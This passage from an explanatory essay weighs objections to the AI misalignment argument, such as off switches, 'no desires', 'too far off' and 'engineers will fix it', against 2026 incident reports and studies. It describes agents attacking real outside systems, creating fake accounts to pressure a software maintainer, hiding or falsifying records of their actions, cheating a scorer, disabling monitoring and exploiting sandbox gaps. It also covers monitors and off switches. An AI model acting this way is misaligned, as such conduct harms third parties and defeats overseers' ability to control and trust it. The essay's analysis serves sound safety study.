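The other models behaved differently. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, attacked real systems but stopped once it realised they were real, though it carried on in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. So learned rules do affect behaviour, and two models of similar capability can differ in how well they follow them.

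There were also mitigating circumstances. The models had been told to hack something, and they ran without the protections against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released products. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. So this offers little support for the view that misaligned AI will pursue power for its own purposes.

Later models also did better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning. In a post on its alignment science blog, Anthropic also reports substantial progress on older tests in which models had resorted to blackmail, but describes newer kinds of failure, including agents that altered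 records or hid a change to a program. Developers seem able to correct a fault once they have found it, but it is less clear how far each correction carries over to faults nobody has found.

### How well outside limits have held

Outside limits have a better record, at least where people set them up properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through recent internal tests for models that had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Anthropic found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources where it had used its own sandbox tools. Models did use gaps left by incorrect settings, but none compromised an outside system that way.

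Incorrect settings also explain the more serious incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environment had been isolated as planned.

A limit protects people only if somebody sets it up correctly every time, and a more capable system will be better at finding any mistake. Sandboxes can also fail, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer might still find the incidents reassuring, because checking settings is a familiar job and such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious as the four it already knew about. But many of those transcripts involved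 no internet access, so the search is weak evidence about what a model does when it meets a gap. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed one of the four.

Anthropic now has something close to an automatic off switch. When a model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly gains internet access, a separate monitor program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This addresses one worry about the off-switch game, that the human may not notice in time. Anthropic found that its new monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

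Another of its monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A monitor that relies on the model's account can repeat the model's mistakes, so it is less independent than a locked door or a bank's payment limit. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

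Strict limits also have drawbacks. After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its new monitoring was reliable. Rijo explains that some of those tests had included internet access so that Anthropic could see how Claude handled real-world tasks. An AI with no internet access, no money and no power to change anything would be very safe, but few people would pay for it. Companies therefore have an ongoing reason to loosen the limits, and they find it harder to switch a system off once customers depend on it.

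### The mistake and the crux

Thinking that naming a constraint solves the problem is a misunderstanding. "Make a profit without causing complaints" sounds complete but leaves open what counts as a complaint and who counts them. "We'll just turn it off" similarly leaves open who will notice the problem, what they will know, and whether the machine can avoid being turned off. The complaint-form example takes a few minutes to explain, and a newcomer who follows it should give up the simple version of the objection. They may still reject the misalignment argument, because they can move to a better version of the objection.

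A stronger version of these objections is that developers will combine learned rules with outside limits, repair both as faults appear, and stay ahead of the systems they build. A key question is whether those protections will hold as AI becomes more capable. More capable models may understand rules better, but they may also be better at finding reasons why a rule doesn't apply. They will find more gaps in a sandbox, though engineers can use AI to look for the same gaps first. Neither the penalty example nor the off-switch game can show whether greater capability will do more to strengthen the protections or to weaken them.

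Both sides can cite the fall from 80% to 30%. Optimists can point to how quickly a serious fault shrank once developers worked on it, and pessimists to the newer models still taking harmful actions in almost a third of runs. Whether further testing would reveal such faults in time is a separate dispute, but this test illustrates one difficulty. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the 30% applies to the real world.

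## The objections that AI has no desires and will understand what we meant

Constraints and off switches matter only if an AI might otherwise do something its owner doesn't want. Many people doubt that it would. One reason they give is that a machine has no desires, so it has no reason to work against anyone. Another is that a very clever machine would know what its owner meant. People often hold both views, but the answers to them are different.

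### Wanting and steering

A chess program feels nothing about losing its queen, but it still defends it, and if its opponent blocks one defence, it searches for another. People who play against the program can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and it works whether or not the system has feelings.

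"Want" can mean a felt desire, like hunger, or it can describe a pattern in behaviour, where a system acts differently in different circumstances but its actions tend towards the same outcome. The misalignment argument requires only the second, which can be called steering. Carlsmith's version explicitly doesn't depend on consciousness. The CEO AI in Gates's interviews would leave the same facts out of its memo whether or not it enjoyed making money.

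One way to check for steering is to put something in the way. A ball rolling downhill stops at a wall, while a chess program whose plan is blocked finds another way to win. If a system can get around many kinds of obstacle, including a person with an off switch, premise 3 applies to it even if it doesn't resent the person.

### Why goal language may still mislead

Someone who accepts all this can still make a better version of the objection, which is that today's AI doesn't steer towards anything in particular. Nobody writes a goal into a language model the way programmers write one into a chess program's code. Developers train the model to predict text, then adjust it towards answers that people or automatic graders score highly. It will help one user argue for a new bypass and the next user argue against it. It does nothing between prompts, and whatever it aims at seems to come from the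 prompt and vanish when the conversation ends.

On this view, "the model wanted to avoid being shut down" may only mean that the prompt resembled the start of a story about a machine that avoids being shut down, and the model continued the story. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) see the same risks in research on scheming AI as in the 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, when researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human traits to their animals.

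That warning applies to the incidents described below, because the accounts include quotes from models' written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect what caused their actions. The actions are stronger evidence. The objection also seems roughly right about an ordinary chatbot, which answers a question and stops.

### One instruction, then hours of work

An agent also starts from a prompt, but after the first step it mostly reads material it has produced or found itself, such as the results of its last action, its own notes and web pages. The human instruction may be one paragraph at the top of a record millions of words long. The agent needed a person to start it, but that person did not choose its steps.

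Small lapses also add up. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping its instructions at each step, the chance that it never oversteps in a 1,000-step task is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real steps are not independent, since an agent that respects a limit once will probably respect it again, so the true figure could be much higher. But a rate of misbehaviour that hardly matters in a chatbot can matter a lot in an agent. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives the growing use of models for long, unsupervised tasks as a reason to study when and why they do unexpected things.

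Prompts can also come from other AI agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on another company's system, noting that its instructions did not cover this. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, calling the message authorisation in its reasoning. The first agent acted only when prompted, but that did not prevent the unauthorised action.

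An agent can also lose track of its assignment over several days. Another agent in the same incident wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." This shows that "it only does what the prompt says" is a poor description of an agent on its third day of work, though it doesn't show that today's models have goals of their own that carry over from one task to the next.

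### Intelligence and goals

The second objection, that a clever AI will understand what we meant, is about what the AI knows. A system could understand a wish without acting on it. A confidence trickster, for example, has to know what the victim wants for the trick to work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a general version of this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not have a goal too complicated for it to represent.

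The thesis is only about what is possible, not whether clever machines will probably have bad goals. Bostrom allows that designers might make a system's goals predictable by building them in. The thesis does rule out inferring that a machine's goals must be sensible because the machine is extremely intelligent. People who use it to show that AI is likely to be dangerous are overreaching, because a clever machine that cares only about paperclips could be possible without anyone ever building one.

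Some people reject even the modest version because they accept moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. A superintelligent machine, they argue, would discover the moral truth and follow it, as dvd suspected many of the politics students believed. That takes three claims:

- Moral truths exist.
- Enough intelligence would find them.
- Any agent that found them would act on them.

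The third is the most doubtful. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever makes moral truths motivating. Expertise in ethics doesn't seem to improve human conduct much either. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) found that ethicists did not behave noticeably better than other professors, though they held stricter views on some questions, such as eating meat. A moral realist can answer that professors have appetites that get in the way, while a machine would not. Even then, a machine that followed the true morality might refuse to do what its owner meant, so moral realism does not guarantee that AI will do what people intend.

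Müller and Cannon (2021) reply differently in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, arguing that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines could escape human control assumes general intelligence of the human kind, which presumably includes the ability to think about whether a goal is worth having, while the orthogonality thesis assumes only skill at reaching goals. If the two premises use different senses of the word, they don't combine into a valid argument.

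This is a good objection to careless statements of the argument. Carlsmith's version mostly avoids it, because his systems need to be good only at planning and at tasks such as research and persuasion, which are all kinds of skill at reaching goals. Müller and Cannon would have to show that any system that good at planning must also be able to question its own aims. Even a system that questioned its aims might not settle on ones that people like.

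### Language models and the literal-minded genie

Early writing about AI risk often describes machines that take wishes literally. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a device that can bring about any outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be far away from it. The device does exactly that by blowing up the building, which throws her body out.

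A modern chatbot asked how to get someone out of a burning building assumes that the person should be alive afterwards. Language models learn a great many of these unspoken conditions from human writing, and they usually guess correctly what a vague request is for. Newcomers who find the paperclip story silly because "it would know we didn't mean that" are right about what the AI would know.

People disagree about whether this undermines the early arguments. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that it weakens them. In his reading, people at Yudkowsky's institute had treated it as very hard to build anything that could judge outcomes about as well as a person does. GPT-4 could already do much of this, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and ask whether people would approve. Barnett concluded that one part of the problem had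 turned out to be easier than they suggested, so they should be more optimistic. He did not accuse them of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values.

Yudkowsky replied that the hard part had always been getting human values into a system's preferences rather than into its picture of the world. *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a post by his colleague Rob Bensinger, gives this some support, since it was published in 2013, long before language models could hold a conversation.

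The reply is right that understanding was never supposed to be enough. But the objection also has merit, because a machine that can judge whether an outcome is acceptable is useful for building safer machines. Developers can have one model check another's work against a written description of what they want. No model could do this in 2007, and stories about literal-minded genies gave readers the impression that conveying a wish would be the main obstacle, which now looks wrong. The remaining worry is that a system trained to satisfy such a model might learn to pursue its approval instead of what the developers wanted.

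### Learning to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for this effect in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run and taught each one that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run behaved more in line with what the grader would reward.

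The design is unusually good at separating what the model knew from how it acted. More training of this kind moved the model's behaviour away from what the users wanted. Ignorance can't easily explain this result, because the researchers had supplied the information about what each party wanted.

The run did not include the safety training that developers normally add to make a model behave well, so the result does not show that finished products behave this way. It also comes from one run of one model, and beliefs researchers implant may work differently from beliefs a model learns in ordinary training. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model will do what people mean once it knows what they mean.

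### A model that could say the attack was wrong

In July 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise.

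Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these came from nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. (This was a separate test from the one in which Mythos 5's malicious software reached 15 systems.)

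Perhaps the model didn't realise that the maintainer was a real person. During the run it called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the moment just before the model submitted the code. Agents on long tasks keep a summary of their work. The researchers added facts to that summary which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real human outside the exercise. They let the model carry on in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

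With about four added facts, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every sample even with 16 added facts. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

In the last result, the model sometimes ignored a direct prohibition, which is alarming, but the prohibition still stopped 22 of 25 attacks. Extensive evidence about a real victim had stopped none. This is somewhat reassuring for people who believe that AI does what it is told. It is much worse news for people who expect AI to work out unwritten limits for itself, because the model could state those limits correctly when asked but did not apply them.

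A sceptic could say that answering a direct question is a different task, and that doing it well doesn't prove the model "knew" anything during the attack. This objection has some merit. Most people would say in a survey that texting while driving is dangerous, and some of them do it without thinking about the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In many of the other runs, the model may never have applied what it knew. That would explain why its actions didn't match its answers, but the mismatch would remain, and the maintainer would have been no better off.

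At other times Mythos 5 explained the danger away. It treated the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been confused, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion.

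### Whether newer models are better

Mythos 5 was the worst in this respect, but six of the seven models whose results the researchers reported often attacked in replays of situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all versions of Claude, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

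The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps because Anthropic had taught it to apply what it knows. But its reasoning also mentioned more often that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this suspicion may explain part of the improvement. If so, the model's good behaviour may not carry over to deployment, which is one of the worries behind premise 4.

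OpenAI's newer models moved in the other direction. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. If greater intelligence alone made models follow what people mean more closely, such attacks should have become less frequent at both companies. How each company trains its models probably matters more. That is good news in one way, because companies can change their training.

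### The Hugging Face incident

The incident that horrified many people in Engagious's focus groups also began with a hacking test. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a collection of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into an assigned program and retrieve a secret code, or "flag", as proof. Most of the agents later involved in the incident were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

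Many of the tasks were close to impossible. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July, one agent got stuck and found a way to leave a request for help on an internal OpenAI service, where other agents saw it.

Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the resulting message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got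 into dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security monitoring noticed unusual activity on 19 July, more than a week after the attack began.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs. But they had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got each flag. So they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first day and received full marks.

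OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions to their tasks, and the outside researchers put more on the scorer. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. They understood that OpenAI meant them to use the intended route, and they used much of that understanding to make it look as though they had. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents tested a method for falsifying the record of an agent's actions. As far as the researchers could tell, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer and rarely considered how to deceive people.

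This account has some weaknesses. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside report, though the investigators took no payment from the company and say they noted any important removals. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they caught it making errors and expect they missed others.

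### "It was told to hack, and it hacked"

dvd's summer students saw nothing strange in any of this, since OpenAI had told a model to hack. A locksmithing student told to open a practice lock has permission to pick a lock, but not to burgle the examiner's office for the marking scheme. The question is how far the permission went.

| | What the test allowed for | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One assigned program | Broke into Hugging Face, a customer's workspace at another company and some of OpenAI's own systems |
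| Method | One specified weakness, with a warning that other routes would fail | Produced the flags another way and tried to disguise it |
| Other agents | No contact | Shared discoveries and divided up the work |
| Internet | No access | Found several ways to reach it |

The last two rows describe how OpenAI had set up the test, and a sceptic could say that blocking an action is not the same as telling an agent not to take it. The second row is harder to dismiss, because Wijk and colleagues report that the written instructions made the limit on method clear. The agents also seemed to know which target was allowed. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the sample of transcripts they checked for this, the researchers found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

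Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections did change what some agents did. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Some agents refused to join the attack. But at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

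The students' reading fits the UK AISI incident better. There the agents did have permission to use the internet, and nobody had told them not to manipulate people. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, though it misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. Yet UK AISI had left out a ban on social engineering because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed one. An employer doesn't tell a new security tester not to harass a volunteer using several invented identities. People who object that AI will understand what we meant expect it to know this kind of thing without being told.

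The students were right that the setting mattered. OpenAI had switched off protections that it gives its customers. In a later test, using the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also traces the behaviour to ordinary causes in training. Complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had then rewarded it. Agents had learned to work together in settings where OpenAI wanted them to, and seem to have carried the habit over to one where it didn't. This is still misalignment, even though none of it requires an AI with a secret ambition. OpenAI describes the results as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

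The incident also bears on LeCun's claim that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One with a very large budget of computing time left hesitated because stopping would give up its chance of passing. It then reasoned that its chance was probably near zero anyway, and agreed. This looks like a calculation rather than fear of death. The agent appeared to value carrying on only as long as there was something left to gain, as instrumental convergence predicts.

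The agents showed more interest in resources. Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and 66 of them showed a general interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure, often without a clear idea of how these would help. The researchers did not check the sorting closely. If it is roughly right, systems with no evident desire to survive were already collecting access in case it proved useful. That access fell far short of the power that Thorstad says the misalignment argument requires.

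## Objections about timing, ordinary engineering and priorities

Someone can accept that AI agents sometimes ignore what people meant and still see no reason to worry yet. They may think that dangerous systems are decades away, that engineers will fix the faults as they fix other bugs, or that the danger is real but other problems matter more. A thought experiment like the CEO AI can't settle these questions, because the answers depend on how fast AI improves and how well testing works.

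### Too far off

Many of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 expected AGI to take more than fifty years, and many of the experts in Field's later survey thought it was too distant to worry about.

The best-known measure of progress since then is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes on half its attempts, so it measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model runs.

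In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months. The difference between those two rates matters to anyone who would rather wait. This is how long it would take to get from 27 hours to longer tasks if growth were perfectly steady:

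| Length of task for a person | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 18 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |

Steady growth is a large assumption, and the measurements are rough. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. METR (2026) also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

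Errors of this kind change the dates less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human timings could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The true figure could then be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace the error would shift the dates by about four months either way.

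Another objection is statistical and concerns the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for AI than those taking 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early progress was easier to achieve than it looked, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, all of which took place above that range.

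Forecasters who follow these numbers have had trouble predicting them too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra called the guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, though it comes from different tasks.

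### Judgement and everyday work

The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers can be checked. Developers can train a model intensively on such tasks because a program can check each attempt immediately. Choosing a research direction is different, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

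*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave models its own staff's work. The best two models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees, which Epoch counts as a failed task. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the other models. A human reviewer would have sent the work back. But Epoch had already dropped one task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try.

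A month later, none of six newer models met Epoch's employee standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. So models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in usefulness, and even the better model needed somebody to check its work.

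The most forceful recent version of the "too far off" objection is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares projections from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's own data on their internal use of AI. For the best models on 1 September, the projection gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that staff could rely on AI at that success rate only for tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

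Naam is criticizing the projection, which somebody derived from an index of benchmark scores, so the 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement. Critics have also suggested to Naam that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of the other two. But the gap is much too large for quibbles about method to explain all of it, and it fits what Epoch saw. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both findings can be true if the intern can do such tasks when someone defines them carefully but often fails at shorter, messier ones.

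A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or two years at METR's recent pace. If everyday work lagged behind benchmarks by a constant ratio, Naam's data would delay the projections for everyday work by two years. Naam makes a stronger claim, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October. If that continues, the lag will keep growing and the table above will be badly wrong about ordinary work, though four months of data from one company is weak evidence that it will.

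### AI that speeds up AI research

Evidence against the timing objection comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research work a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the methods have sped up, they must now be improving three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives these two inputs equal weight, so if the computing power for experiments can't grow any faster, the work has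 to grow by the square of the speed-up, and improving methods three times as fast takes nine times the work. Cotra's estimate is roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. If gains of that size led to AIs that are still better at research, progress could accelerate very quickly.

Four days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their own forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly AI that a company would choose over the best human research team if it could keep only one. Daniel Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

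Outsiders can't check the estimate all this rests on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

The strength of the timing objection depends on the version of it being made. The claim that AI can't do long tasks on its own was fair in 2022 but is now false. The claim that AGI is at least fifty years away is now very hard to hold with confidence. A person can still reasonably believe that AI able to replace people across most mental work is some years off, because AI's judgement is improving more slowly than its coding and may need ideas nobody has had yet.

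That belief is less reassuring than it seems, because Carlsmith's version of the argument only requires systems to excel at some tasks that bring power. The models that broke into Hugging Face's servers had much the same uneven abilities that Epoch and METR describe. They were very good at hacking but had poor judgement about whether to do it. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars works only if there will be plenty of time to act once the problem gets closer. If alignment takes ten years to solve and AGI takes eight, starting now would already be two years late.

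### Engineers will fix it

Many of the researchers Gates interviewed thought that developers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a careful version of this view in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry about the long-term future. He expected AI to improve gradually, so problems would show up in weaker systems first, and he expected researchers to fix the causes and not just the symptoms.

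There are good reasons to take this objection seriously. Customers who buy an AI agent suffer directly if it lies to them or deletes their files, so the company that sells it has a commercial reason to fix those faults, whereas a factory that pollutes a river can harm people downstream who aren't its customers. Unlike air-crash investigators, AI developers can also return a model to the moment before it misbehaved and rerun it a thousand times with one detail changed, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5.

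The best example yet came in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI found the fault before customers did and accepted a delay in a very competitive market, releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

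The decision supports Shah's optimism, with two reservations. It shows OpenAI's tests can find some faults but provides no information about the faults they miss. And a company that cancels a release may still run the model internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of a model OpenAI had never released.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models, as of July, posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this judgement mainly on the models' inability to cause such harm and less on safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect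 a higher risk. Unlike a safety case based on good engineering, one based on limited capability necessarily weakens as models become more capable.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because earlier Anthropic models did not seem to have it. Ordinary engineers reason this way all the time, and they are usually right. But the report lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", and that models may realise they are in a test more often than Anthropic believes. If either is true, the record of earlier models is a poor guide to the next one.

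### Whether early failures are visible and survivable

Fixing faults as they appear works when people can see a fault and can still fix it. Aviation meets both conditions, since a crash is obvious and does not stop engineers from improving the next aircraft. Much of the disagreement about relying on ordinary engineering is over whether AI will meet them too.

Companies have found and published many failures, but some took a long time to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to another organisation's system in January 2026. Anthropic's first search missed this incident, and the company discovered it only in August, while putting together transcripts to share with METR. A system that tried to avoid detection would presumably be even harder to catch.

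Every known failure so far has been survivable, and optimists can fairly count that in their favour. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR thought July's models were safe on the grounds that they couldn't do catastrophic damage. Their record doesn't show that models capable of such damage would be safe.

Whether testing is good enough depends on whether people can recover from the faults it misses. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one new model in ten has a serious fault and that testing catches nine in ten of those faults. Then 1% of models are released with a serious fault, which would be an excellent record for most software. Over 20 models, the chance that at least one such fault gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. That hardly matters if the result is a bad week and a patch, but it is far too high if the result might be a permanent loss of control.

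Speed affects both conditions. If AI research goes twice as fast, engineers have half as long to understand each model before the next arrives, unless AI speeds up their safety work equally. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

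Shah's more recent work still relies on gradual progress, but he no longer leaves misalignment to the normal course of research. In the 2025 Google DeepMind paper he led, he and his coauthors assume that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research effort behind them, so developers can test their protections on weaker systems first. They also argue that for severe harms, it is not good enough to wait for the damage before acting. An engineer who agrees with both points accepts that the misalignment argument describes work that needs to be done, and is fairly hopeful about doing it.

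### Other problems matter more

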